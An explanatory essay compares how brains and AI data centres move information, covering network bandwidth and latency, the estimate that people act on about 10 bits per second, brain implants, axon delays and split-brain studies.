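# Intelligence in one brain and intelligence spread across data centres: speed, reach and coordination

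## What is being compared when brains are set against data centres?

A surgeon passes on her skill at an operation by teaching it, and a trainee needs years of watching and supervised practice before she can operate alone. An AI model stores what it has learned in a file of numbers. A large model has about a trillion of them, which at one byte each take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Google offers AI customers connections in steps of 3.2 trillion bits per second, according to Koley and Singh's *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks* (2026). One such connection can send the file to another building in two and a half seconds, and the machines there can then do whatever those in the first building could.

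Those seconds cover only the copying. Making the file takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Training a model is slow the first time, as is working out a new surgical operation. The difference in speed appears afterwards, because a second surgeon still has to learn the operation, while a second machine needs only a copy of the file.

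Any intelligence has to move information, whether between regions of a brain, between people or between chips. Brains and data centres do this at very different speeds, but a speed means little unless we know what is moving, between which two points, and how much of it the receiver can use.

### Bits, bandwidth and delay

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and eight bits make a byte. Network engineers usually count in bits per second and chip makers in bytes per second, so a chip maker's figure has to be multiplied by eight before the two can be compared. A gigabit is a billion bits, a terabit is a thousand billion and a petabit is a million billion.

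Microsoft has a data centre in Wisconsin and another in Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. A lorry that carried 10,000 hard disks of 20 terabytes each between them in twelve hours would deliver data at an average of about 37 terabits per second. That is its *bandwidth*, the number of bits a channel can carry per second, and it is more than ten times the bandwidth of the Google connection. *Latency* is the delay between sending a signal and its arrival, whatever the size of the load. The lorry's latency is twelve hours, even for a single "yes", while light in a straight glass fibre would cover the same distance in about 6 milliseconds. A second lorry would double the bandwidth without changing the latency.

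Whether bandwidth or delay matters more depends on how much data is sent. Koley and Singh calculate that a petabyte of training data takes 22.2 hours to send at 100 gigabits per second and 0.7 hours at 3.2 terabits per second, so a few milliseconds of delay are negligible. A short message takes practically the same time on both connections, because nearly all of that time is the signal's travel time.

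Neither quantity measures how much the receiver gains. The *useful information rate* is the number of bits per second that change what the receiver does or knows, excluding redundancy and noise. Suppose all 10,000 disks hold the same 20 terabytes. The lorry's bandwidth is still 37 terabits per second, but its useful information rate drops to under 4 gigabits per second, or to zero if the staff in Atlanta already have the data.

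### What a model is, and what a copy is

Current AI models are neural networks, which are made up of layers of simple calculating units. Connections pass numbers from one layer to the next, and the strengths of these connections are called *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how early layers of an image model may pick out edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These features emerge as training adjusts the weights, without a programmer writing them in. The file that is sent between buildings in seconds contains these weights.

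A language model reads and writes *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. In the main stage of training, the model is given a passage and predicts the next token. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 40 per cent. The training program then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made "Paris" more probable, and by how much. It does this for a whole batch of passages and averages the results to get the *gradient*, a list of small changes to the weights that would improve the model's predictions on that batch. The program applies the changes and moves on to the next batch. A gradient has one entry for each weight, so training a trillion-weight model requires a new list of a trillion numbers at every step.

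*Inference* is the use of a model after training. The model reads a prompt and produces an answer token by token, usually without any change to its weights. A brain does not separate learning from use in this way, so every operation a surgeon performs also changes her brain a little. When a user corrects a model, the correction stays in that conversation unless the developer stores it somewhere the model can look it up or trains the model further.

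To serve many users at once, a company loads the same file onto many sets of chips. Each running instance is a *copy*. Copies have identical weights but differ in the text they have received. A copy that works through a task over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser is an *agent*. A single copy usually runs across several chips. The current Rubin chip from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte file needs at least four. In practice it needs more, because the chips also have to hold working data.

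### Three kinds of communication

"Communication" can mean signals between the parts of one mind, exchanges between separate minds, or the passing on of what a mind has learned. Each kind has a human and a machine version, and what limits one kind need not limit the others.

The parts of one mind are regions that nerve fibres connect in a brain, or chips that each hold a share of the weights in an AI system. These parts constantly exchange intermediate results, and a chip that needs its neighbour's result can do nothing until it arrives. Bandwidth matters, but the typical bottleneck is this waiting. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) warn in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* that one slow machine can hold back an entire cluster during training.

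Chip designers work hard to shorten the wait. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give the example of 1,024 of Google's AI chips wired as a three-dimensional grid of 8 by 8 by 16, with each row closed into a ring. Two chips are at most half a ring apart in each direction, so the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. For the chip it designed to run models, Google replaced the grid with a layout that needs at most seven hops. It kept the grid for its training chip because most of the traffic there runs between neighbours.

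The capacity of the cable hardly matters when separate minds communicate, whether they are two people talking or two copies of a model writing text to each other. A copy that wrote 100 tokens a second would produce about 4,000 bits of plain text per second, and a connection of 800 gigabits per second could carry 200 million such streams. The limit is how fast the sender can put its information into a message and how fast the receiver can use it. For people, this may be as little as 10 bits per second, by one well-known estimate.

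The surgeon cannot pass on her skill directly, because it is stored in the connections of her brain, and nobody can read those out or write them into another head. Her explanations guide the trainee, but the trainee's brain has to build its own connections, and the bottleneck is practice. A finished model can be copied as a file, and only the file's size and the link's bandwidth limit how fast. When many copies learn at the same time from different data, they have to combine gradients to pool the results, and the bottleneck becomes how often they must exchange a trillion numbers. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton bases his argument for the advantage of digital minds on this kind of sharing.

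However, this works only between networks with the same structure. A model with a different structure cannot use another model's gradients and must learn from its outputs instead, which is much closer to how the surgeon teaches her trainee. Developers routinely train models this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the process, called distillation, as training a "student" model on answers written by a stronger "teacher".

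Popular comparisons often mix these cases, setting the raw capacity of a link between parts of one system, whether or not it carries anything useful, against the useful information rate of a whole person. For example, dividing the 24 terabits per second between two chips in a rack, on NVIDIA's latest hardware, by a person's 10 bits per second suggests that machines communicate more than two trillion times faster. It would be fairer to compare the chip link with the traffic between regions of a brain, and human speech with the few thousand bits of text per second that one copy of a model can write, a good part of which is redundant. Machines may still be faster in both comparisons, but the two-trillion figure doesn't show by how much.

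### From the chip to the distant site

A cloud AI system is a large physical object. Its smallest relevant part is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The fastest link in the system is between an accelerator and its own memory. It carries 154 terabits per second in NVIDIA's Rubin and between 52 and 69 in the two Google chips that Gupta and Mugazambi describe.

Chips sit together in racks, cabinets that hold 72 of them in NVIDIA's design. Short links inside the rack let each chip exchange data with the others at 24 terabits per second. The rate is 6.4 terabits per second on hardware Meta designed itself, according to Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*. Engineers call this level the *scale-up* network, and the parts of one copy usually exchange their results over it.

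A chip loses most of its bandwidth when it communicates outside its rack. The network that connects racks is called the *scale-out* network. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes data centres in which hundreds of thousands of chips share one network, with 800 gigabits per second from chip to chip across racks. NVIDIA lists 3.6 terabits per second for each Rubin chip, counting both directions. The traffic passes through switches, which direct data from one cable to another. Meta's newest switch has 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second each. Engineers rate such a network by dividing it into two equal halves on paper and adding up the bandwidth between them. For 134,000 of Google's chips, Siman-Tov and Singh put the total at up to 47 petabits per second, or roughly 700 gigabits per second for each chip in one half.

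Distance matters even inside a data centre. Microsoft calls the speed of light a key bottleneck and stacks its racks on two storeys, so that cables can also run vertically and the chips can be closer together.

The electricity available at a site limits how large it can grow. NVIDIA estimates 40,000 Rubin chips for every 100 megawatts, and Koley and Singh point out that moving power to a data centre is far harder than moving data out of it over fibre. Companies therefore build where they can get power and connect the sites afterwards. The industry calls these connections *scale-across*, a term that an Oracle architect quoted by RCR Wireless uses loosely, for distances from 10 kilometres to thousands.

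Capacities at this level vary widely with the number of fibres. Deaton's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* reports that the American research network Internet2 got 57.6 terabits per second out of a single pair of fibres over 300 kilometres. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions, as much as several hundred such fibre pairs would carry. A whole site has to share that capacity, so if it were divided among 100,000 chips, each would get 160 to 480 gigabits per second. Meta also states that the networks inside its buildings can typically generate about 4.5 times more traffic than the links out of them can take.

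| Level | What it connects | Rough bandwidth per chip | Current examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A chip and its own memory | 100 Tb/s | 154 Tb/s (NVIDIA); 52 to 69 Tb/s (Gupta and Mugazambi) |
| Rack | Chips in the same rack | 10 Tb/s | 24 Tb/s (NVIDIA); 6.4 Tb/s (Sunkad and Baldonado) |
| Site | Chips in different racks | 1 Tb/s | 0.8 Tb/s (Microsoft); 3.6 Tb/s, both directions together (NVIDIA) |
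| Between sites | Whole data centres | Up to about 0.5 Tb/s if 100,000 chips share the link | 16 to 48 Pb/s shared by a region (Meta); 57.6 Tb/s on one fibre pair (Deaton) |

Bandwidth per chip falls about tenfold from memory to rack, about tenfold again from rack to site, and further between sites. A company can narrow that gap by laying more fibre, but this does not reduce latency. A signal crosses 200 metres of fibre inside a building in about a millionth of a second, and takes well over 5,000 times as long to travel from Wisconsin to Atlanta. This is one reason why two large clusters with a fast link between them do not necessarily behave like one machine, as Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* cautions.

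## How fast can a person take in and pass on information?

Manufacturers publish the bandwidth of their chips and cables, but a person's has to be worked out from behaviour. Psychologists have done this since the 1950s by timing people as they press keys, move their arms or name what they see. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) collected these measurements, added figures from typing, video games and memory contests, and found that people handle about 10 bits per second in nearly all of these tasks. That figure counts only information that makes a difference to the task, and much of the dispute about it concerns the information they left out.

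### Counting actions in bits

The method starts with the number of different things a person could do in a given time. If all are equally likely, the number of bits is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single one out. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister gives the example of a typist who could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Ten questions are enough to identify the string, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

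Actions are rarely equally likely, so Zheng and Meister use *entropy*, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced when he founded information theory. An action with probability p contributes −p × log₂ p bits, and the entropy H is the sum over all possible actions. An action that is certain to happen contributes nothing. They then subtract the noise to get the information I:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

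H(A) is the uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. If a typist copies a manuscript without mistakes, the manuscript determines every keystroke, so H(A|C) is zero. Holding a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not change the text, so that variation does not count.

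An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which at 5 characters a word is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Most people, for example, can complete "Yours sinc" at the end of a letter without seeing the rest. If all the keys on a 32-key keyboard were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 5 bits, and the same typing speed would give 50 bits per second. Typists rely on the predictability of English, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

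Most people type more slowly than that. The 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). By the same calculation, that is about 4 bits per second.

Memory contests provide a check that does not rely on estimating how predictable English is. In "Speed Cards", contestants look through a shuffled deck for as long as they like, then recall the order after a delay. The first card can be any of 52, the second any of the remaining 51, and so on, which gives about 2²²⁶ possible orders. Remembering the right one takes about 226 bits. The record holder in 2018 inspected the deck in 12.74 seconds, taking in 226 / 12.74 = 17.7 bits per second.

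Zheng and Meister's figures range from about 5 to 50 bits per second:

| Activity | Bits per second | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 5 minutes |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 | minutes |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 | minutes |
| Typing English | 10 | minutes to hours |
| Moving the arm between targets | 10 to 12 | about 15 seconds |
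| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 | 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English | about 13 | minutes to hours |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | minutes |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | under a minute |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 | half a second |

The higher values are less certain than the lower ones. The figure for recognising objects comes from a 1956 experiment in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. Most could name two. If each name is a choice from a vocabulary of 1,000 nouns, two names carry 20 bits, or 40 bits per second, but nobody had to sustain that rate beyond a single glimpse.

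The estimate for reading also looks too high. Zheng and Meister assume that the eye takes in 7 to 9 letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds, or 340 to 540 words a minute. But they also say that skimming triples a reader's speed to as much as 700 words a minute, which implies an ordinary speed of about 230 words a minute, or 19 bits per second.

Their Tetris figure of 7 bits per second may instead be too low. They allow up to 36 placements for a piece, or 5.2 bits, and three to four pieces a second, which gives an upper bound of 15 to 21 bits per second.

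Zheng and Meister expect many of their estimates to be right only to within a factor of two, so ten bits per second is best read as an order of magnitude. An error of that size matters little when this rate is compared with figures in the millions or billions.

### Why speech has two rates

The table lists listening to speech at 13 bits per second and speaking at 39, although a listener who follows a talk has to keep up with the speaker. The lower figure comes from the same method as the typing example, which counts each character as 1 bit. Guidelines for instructional recordings recommend 160 words a minute, or 13 characters a second.

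Zheng and Meister take the higher figure from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019). In that paper, Coupé and colleagues analysed recordings of 17 languages, multiplied the information density of speech by its speed, and got about 39 bits per second across the languages. Density tends to fall as speed rises, because fast speech tends to consist of common words that carry little information, and speakers slow down for words that listeners would not expect from the context.

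At 160 words a minute, 39 bits per second would mean about 3 bits per character, three times the value in the typing example. The estimates differ because they treat different amounts of the language as predictable. After "The surgeon washed her", most listeners expect "hands", so an estimate that ignores the rest of the sentence overstates how much information the word carries. According to Zheng and Meister, Coupé and colleagues acknowledge that their figure doesn't account for much of this predictability and that the true rate is lower.

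The same speech can therefore count as 13 or 39 bits per second, so a comparison between people and machines has to count both in the same way. As plain text at 8 bits per character, the speech would come to about 107 bits per second, which is the figure to compare with the 4,000 bits of text per second that one fast copy of a language model produces.

### From a gigabit to ten bits

The senses can take in far more information than people can act on. Daylight vision depends on cones, the light-sensitive cells in the retina. A cone's voltage varies with light over a range of about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it has roughly 100 distinguishable levels. Its signal can change about 20 times a second. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel then gives 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits per second per cone. The 6 million cones in one eye together reach 1.6 gigabits per second.

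Zheng and Meister round this to 1 gigabit per second and divide it by 10 bits per second. The result is 100 million, which Meister calls the largest unexplained number in brain science.

However, the ratio compares a bandwidth with a useful information rate. The cones could transmit 1.6 gigabits per second only if the light on each cone changed as strongly and quickly as possible, independently of the light on its neighbours. In an ordinary scene, neighbouring cones receive almost the same light, and much of the picture stays the same from moment to moment.

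Part of the reduction happens before the signal leaves the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which send electrical pulses called spikes. If the fibres average 50 spikes a second each, which takes a strong stimulus, and each spike carries 2 bits, the nerve can carry 100 megabits per second. The ratio measured from the optic nerve is 10 million.

Some of that information is redundant too, but removing the redundancy would still leave a large gap. Streaming a high-definition film takes about 5 million bits per second, according to the New York Times, even after compression has removed most of the redundancy. That is half a million times the 10 bits per second a viewer can use.

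The value of 2 bits per spike comes from experiments on single neurons. Researchers present a changing stimulus, record the spikes and test how accurately they can reconstruct the stimulus from the timing of the spikes alone. They find 1 to 4 bits per spike for many types of neuron. Zheng and Meister take these values from Borst and Theunissen's 1999 review, *Information theory and neural coding*. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, typically fires a few times a second, so it can transmit about 10 bits per second, which is also the rate for a whole person.

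Weak or noisy neurons therefore cannot explain why people are so slow. Zheng and Meister think the change from parallel to serial processing explains much of it. The retina sends its million signals at once, but people at a party can follow only one conversation, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. No one knows why thinking has to work this way. The prefrontal cortex, which plays a large part in planning and decisions, has about a billion neurons, yet a simulated circuit of just 2,000 can reproduce many features of how macaques make simple decisions.

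Meister suspects that the brain needs many of its neurons to switch between tasks. Drivers look from the road to the mirror to the speedometer and need a different 10 bits each time, so the brain has to reroute its signals every few hundred milliseconds. He points out that nobody has explored this experimentally, because most laboratory tasks have a person or an animal repeat the same thing.

### Is the figure too low?

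Blindfolded cubing separates the time a person needs to take in information from the time needed to act on it. The competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and Tommy Cherry inspected his in about 5.5 seconds during a record solve in 2023, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. He then took a little over 7 seconds to solve it. Many people suspect that the fingers or the tongue hold back a much faster mind, but if the hands were the main bottleneck here, the inspection should have taken a much smaller share of the time.

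There is only weak evidence for photographic memory, which would be a clear exception. In a 1970 report, one woman seemed to remember a random pattern of 100 by 100 dots after looking at it for two minutes. At one bit per dot, that is 83 bits per second. Zheng and Meister could find no later study that supported the result, and nobody with a photographic memory has come to dominate memory contests.

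Other impressive feats also involve a low rate of information intake. An artist became known for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he had correctly drawn 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits per second.

People might also take in a great deal without noticing, and this is harder to rule out. Zheng and Meister's main example is a series of experiments with kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. But the kittens only had to learn that the lines around them fell within a range of about 40 degrees rather than the full 180, which takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

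The calculation shows that a visible change in the brain need not contain much information. It is little guide to how a child learns to recognise hundreds of faces or to catch a ball. Zheng and Meister concede that learning outside conscious perception could in principle bypass the limit. Their estimate that a person takes in less than 4 gigabytes in a hundred years holds only if such learning does not.

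Movement is the most serious gap. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told the New York Times that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. But it leaves out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and a colleague, Pruszynski, then published a critique in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, cites it as an example of resistance to Zheng and Meister's figure.

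Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, has estimated the information rate of human posture. It considers 14 groups of joints, allows each 10 positions and samples them 10 times a second. A choice among 10 positions carries about 3.3 bits, so the total is 14 × 3.3 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. The company adds that many joints can move much more finely, which would raise the estimate.

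However, the calculation treats every joint as independent and every new position as unpredictable. When a person walks, the angle of the knee is a good guide to the angle of the hip and to where the knee will be a tenth of a second later. The useful information rate could be well below 465. Even at 465, the gap between the eye and behaviour would be about 2 million to one.

People also do not seem to get far beyond 10 bits per second when they aim their movements. In the experiments behind the arm-movement figure in the table, practised volunteers moved their forearms between small targets as fast as they could. Their best results were 10 to 12 bits per second on all four versions of the task.

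*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. A skilled cuber chooses a turn, or a practised sequence of turns, only a few times a second. The spinal cord, the cerebellum and feedback from the fingertips control the grip, muscles and joints, and the cube's mechanics account for the rest of the movement. Zheng and Meister count only the choice, while Sauerbrei also wants to count the activity that carries it out.

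For communication between people, the slower stream of choices is the relevant one, because it contains what a speaker decides to say. Leaving out the faster stream matters more for skills. Much of what a surgeon has learned lies in the control of her hands, and she cannot put it into words at any speed, which is one more reason her trainee has to practise.

### What a short sentence can do

Everyday conversation seems to convey more than 10 bits per second would allow. When a surgeon tells her regular team "same as yesterday", she settles which instruments to use, how to position the patient and what order to follow, with a phrase that carries about 17 bits at 1 bit per character.

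Jiang explains that a speaker only has to point to knowledge the listener already has and say what has changed. The surgeon's 17 bits identify one of the plans her team knows, but they do not contain the plan. A newcomer who was not there the day before would learn almost nothing from the same sentence, and the surgeon would need many minutes to explain the procedure in full.

Shared knowledge therefore does not change the information rate, but it greatly increases the effect each bit can have. So the rate is a poor guide to how well two people who know each other can work together, though it is a better guide to how long it takes to build up their shared knowledge.

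### Can brain implants remove the limit?

Brain implants record the activity of neurons through electrodes, and a computer translates it into text or movement. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes such implants, argued in 2018 that people "have a bandwidth problem" because communication through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so the implant would be no faster than a telephone.

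The measured speeds of brain implants are lower. In 2021, Willett and colleagues decoded a paralysed person's intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Their 2023 speech implant reached 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second. This is an enormous gain for people who cannot speak or type, and implants could become faster. But even an implant that matched a narrator's 160 words a minute would deliver only 13 bits per second.

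Interfaces that don't require surgery can be much slower still. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) tested one worn as a headband. Users pointed at targets at 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with the headband and at 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse.

More electrodes would increase the raw data. An implant with 1,000 electrodes that took 20,000 readings a second from each, at 10 bits per reading, would record 200 megabits per second, and one with 10,000 electrodes would record ten times as much. Jiang argues that what the user can express will not grow in proportion, because software must first extract brain states that it can tell apart, and the user must then choose and confirm the ones he or she means to express.

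Speech shows why the last stage is necessary. An implant may pick up words that its user is preparing to say, but also words that the user is only reading silently or has decided not to say. The better it detects these words, the more of them the user has to accept or reject. Prediction can reduce this work, as it does on a phone keyboard. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, while implants bypass damaged nerves and make fewer errors, and smaller gains later, when the main limit is how quickly the user can decide what to say next.

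Jiang presents no new measurements, and the existing ones cannot settle whether people have a faster stream of thought that ordinary tasks don't reveal, because nearly all of them come from people using their hands or voices. Jiang accepts that this is an empirical question. The cubing and card records are evidence against such a stream, at least for taking in information. An implant user who could express intended text at 500 words a minute, or about 40 bits per second, would be strong evidence for it.

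A high data rate can be worthwhile even if the user's output remains slow, because the useful signals are faint and spread over many neurons. A system may have to record millions of bits to recover a few reliable ones. Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in high data rates, bases its case on control of the body, for which it uses the figure of 465 bits per second, and on restoring experience as well as function. It does not promise faster thought, and it takes Zheng and Meister's result as an argument against the idea that implants will let people transcend their limits.

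Implants could also send signals into the brain, which raises the hope of loading a skill like a file. Jiang considers this unrealistic for physical skills. A pattern of activity from one pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles, senses and past experience, and people build that fit through practice. Stimulation might speed up practice by giving better feedback. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could ever write facts or abstract concepts into a brain.

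## Why must a brain sit in one place when a machine need not?

Brain regions communicate through axons, the long fibres that carry neurons' spikes. A spike travels along a typical axon between distant parts of the cortex at about a jogger's pace, while light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second. A signal therefore takes about as long to cross five centimetres of brain as 4,000 kilometres of optical fibre. A machine spread out that far may still be held back by the delay, because its chips compute much faster than neurons.

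### Slow fibres

The speed of a signal along an axon depends on the axon's thickness and on myelin, a fatty sheath that insulates it. In axons with this sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, by about 5 metres per second for each micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, measured such axons under an electron microscope in samples from three human brains. The diameters ranged from 0.16 to 9 micrometres, which implies speeds from about 0.8 to 45 metres per second. Thick axons were rare, and the median diameter in most samples was close to half a micrometre, which implies a speed of about 2.5 metres per second.

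The longest fibres within one hemisphere are about 15 centimetres long. A spike takes 60 milliseconds to travel that distance along an axon of median thickness. To arrive in 5 milliseconds, it would have to travel at 30 metres per second, which requires an axon 6 micrometres thick.

Signals between the left and right halves of the brain cross the corpus callosum, a broad bundle of axons. Ringo and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, calculated that an average fibre between the temporal lobes, at the sides of the head, has a one-way delay of over 25 milliseconds. Measurements vary with the method and the brain region, and *Motor Control and Neural Plasticity through Interhemispheric Interactions* gives a range of 4 to 50 milliseconds. *Interhemispheric Transfer Time Asymmetry of Visual Information Depends on Eye Dominance* reports average crossing times of 8.9 milliseconds over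 the centre of the head and 22.2 milliseconds further back, measured with scalp electrodes in left-handed volunteers. Liewald and colleagues warn that electrical recordings tend to favour the fastest fibres, so the true average could be longer.

A single crossing between the hemispheres may do little harm, but if they had to exchange intermediate results ten times before they reached an answer, the signals would spend a quarter of a second in transit. Ringo and colleagues suggest that the brain avoids this delay by keeping all the neurons for a detailed, time-critical task in one hemisphere, and that this is why the hemispheres specialise. They call this a conjecture. If it is right, the hemispheres of other large brains, such as those of elephants and whales, should also be strongly specialised.

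The anatomy of the corpus callosum fits the idea that timing matters, though it does not test the conjecture. Aboitiz and Montiel report in *Hundred million years of interhemispheric communication* that the parts connecting sensory areas have a higher proportion of thick, fast fibres than those connecting areas for more abstract processing. Engineers follow a similar rule when they keep the chips that run one copy of a model in the same rack.

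### What faster wiring would cost

Doubling the diameter of an axon doubles the speed of its signals but quadruples its volume. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* adds that thick, heavily sheathed axons use much more energy, even when they carry no signals. These space and energy needs limit the brain to a few thick axons, which it uses mainly for long distances.

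Large brains already devote a lot of space to wiring. White matter, the tissue that contains the long sheathed axons, fills 6 per cent of the neocortex in hedgehogs and over 40 per cent in humans. In *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, Zhang and Sejnowski (2000) found that white matter grows faster in volume than grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local connections. Liewald and colleagues give the exponent as 4/3, so a brain with 8 times as much grey matter would have 16 times as much white matter.

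Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, compared several groups of mammals and rejected a single law of this kind. They concluded that the relationship differs between groups, that brains do not minimise their wiring, and that the ratio of white to grey matter depends on how the cortex folds. If they are right, saving wiring explains less about the shape of the brain than many researchers assumed, although a larger brain still needs longer fibres.

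Thickening all the fibres would not rescue it, for a reason that a short calculation by Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, makes clear. Suppose that N neurons each send one axon of length L and diameter D to a distant region. The axons take up a volume of about N × L × D². They also have to span the brain, whose volume is about L³. If the axons fill most of the brain, the two volumes are equal, and L = √N × D. The delay T is the length divided by the speed, and the speed is B × D, where B is the 5 metres per second for each micrometre:

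T = L / (B × D) = √N / B

Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they also enlarge the brain and lengthen every route by the same factor, so their diameter does not affect the delay. With the 10 billion neurons that Wen and Chklovskii assume for the human neocortex, the delay is about 20 milliseconds. For a mouse, with 10 million, it is 0.6 milliseconds. By the same formula, a brain with 100 times as many neurons as ours would have a delay of 200 milliseconds. These values are reliable only to within a factor of ten or so, and the model gives all long axons the same thickness, whereas a real brain can reserve a few fast ones for urgent signals.

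A delay as short as 20 milliseconds is possible only because most neurons are not directly connected. If every neuron in the human neocortex were close enough to every other to form a connection, the wiring would increase the delay to several seconds. Wen and Chklovskii take one millisecond as the longest tolerable delay in a local circuit, which limits such a dense network to about 10,000 neurons, roughly the size of a cortical column. The brain joins many of these dense networks with sparse long-distance links. Wen and Chklovskii argue that it keeps most of its long axons out of the grey matter because the axons would push neighbouring neurons apart and slow the local circuits.

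### How much passes between the hemispheres?

The rate at which information crosses the corpus callosum depends on how many axons it has, how often they fire and how much information each spike carries. StatPearls' *Neuroanatomy, Corpus Callosum* gives about 200 million axons, while Fabri and Polonara (2023) give 200 to 800 million.

The firing rate is harder to establish, because electrodes find active neurons more easily than silent ones. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) calculated it from the brain's energy supply. He started with the glucose that the cortex consumes and subtracted what the cells need to stay alive and ready to fire. A spike in a human cortical neuron uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, a third of it to send the spike along the axon. The remaining energy therefore supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about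 one every six seconds.

Neurons can fire up to 100 times a second for short periods, but few can do so at once. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the brain has enough energy for only about one neuron in 312 to send such a signal at any moment. If cortical neurons averaged 13 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole body normally does. Even when Lennie assumed that each spike used little energy and that energy was plentiful, the average that the supply could sustain rose only to 0.94 spikes per second.

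Zheng and Meister cite Lennie's paper for a typical rate of "a few spikes per second", which is well above even that generous estimate. A reasonable range for the callosum is therefore 0.16 to 3 spikes per second. At about 2 bits per spike, the low estimate is 200 million × 0.16 × 2, or 64 million bits per second, and the high estimate is 800 million × 3 × 2, or 4.8 billion. Both estimates combine the two directions and assume that callosal neurons fire about as often as other neurons in the cortex.

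| Link | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech, useful information | 13 to 39 |
| Speech, as a standard digital telephone line carries it | 64,000 |
| Left and right hemispheres | 64 million to 4.8 billion |
| One current AI chip and the others in its rack | 24 trillion |

The hemispheres exchange at least a million times as much information as two people in conversation if only the useful information in speech is counted, but this ratio overstates the difference. The figure of 2 bits per spike excludes the noise in each neuron but still counts redundancy between neurons, and many callosal axons probably carry similar signals. The telephone figure also contains a lot of redundancy, and comparing the hemispheres with it gives a ratio of 1,000 to 75,000. The chip link has 5,000 to 375,000 times the capacity of the callosum, though a running model may not use all of it.

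The callosum carries very little data by the standards of a data centre. One 800-gigabit port could carry more than 160 times the high estimate. If somebody could read the spikes in every callosal axon and reproduce them at the other end, a single optical fibre could join two hemispheres up to 5,000 kilometres apart without exceeding the 25-millisecond delay that Ringo and colleagues calculated for an axon. Nobody can build an interface to 200 million axons, so the hemispheres have to stay within reach of living fibres.

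### When surgeons cut the link

In some patients with severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum to stop seizures from spreading. Each hemisphere then has to rely on the information it receives directly, and the right hemisphere sees only the left half of the visual field. In a typical experiment, a patient looks at the centre of a screen while the word "key" flashes on the left. The patient reports seeing nothing, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech and the word never reached it. But the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, can pick out a key by touch from a set of hidden objects.

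Most patients nevertheless manage everyday life with little difficulty. Some deeper pathways between the hemispheres remain intact, and patients can move their eyes so that both hemispheres see the same thing. Careful testing reveals the split, and *Split-Brain Babies* says the patients' experience is in many ways like that of "two individuals sharing one body". Roger Sperry, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on these patients, believed that each hemisphere had its own conscious mind.

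Yair Pinto and colleagues disputed this in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients who could report that a shape had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and roughly where, whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. But the patients could not say whether a shape on the left matched one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness.

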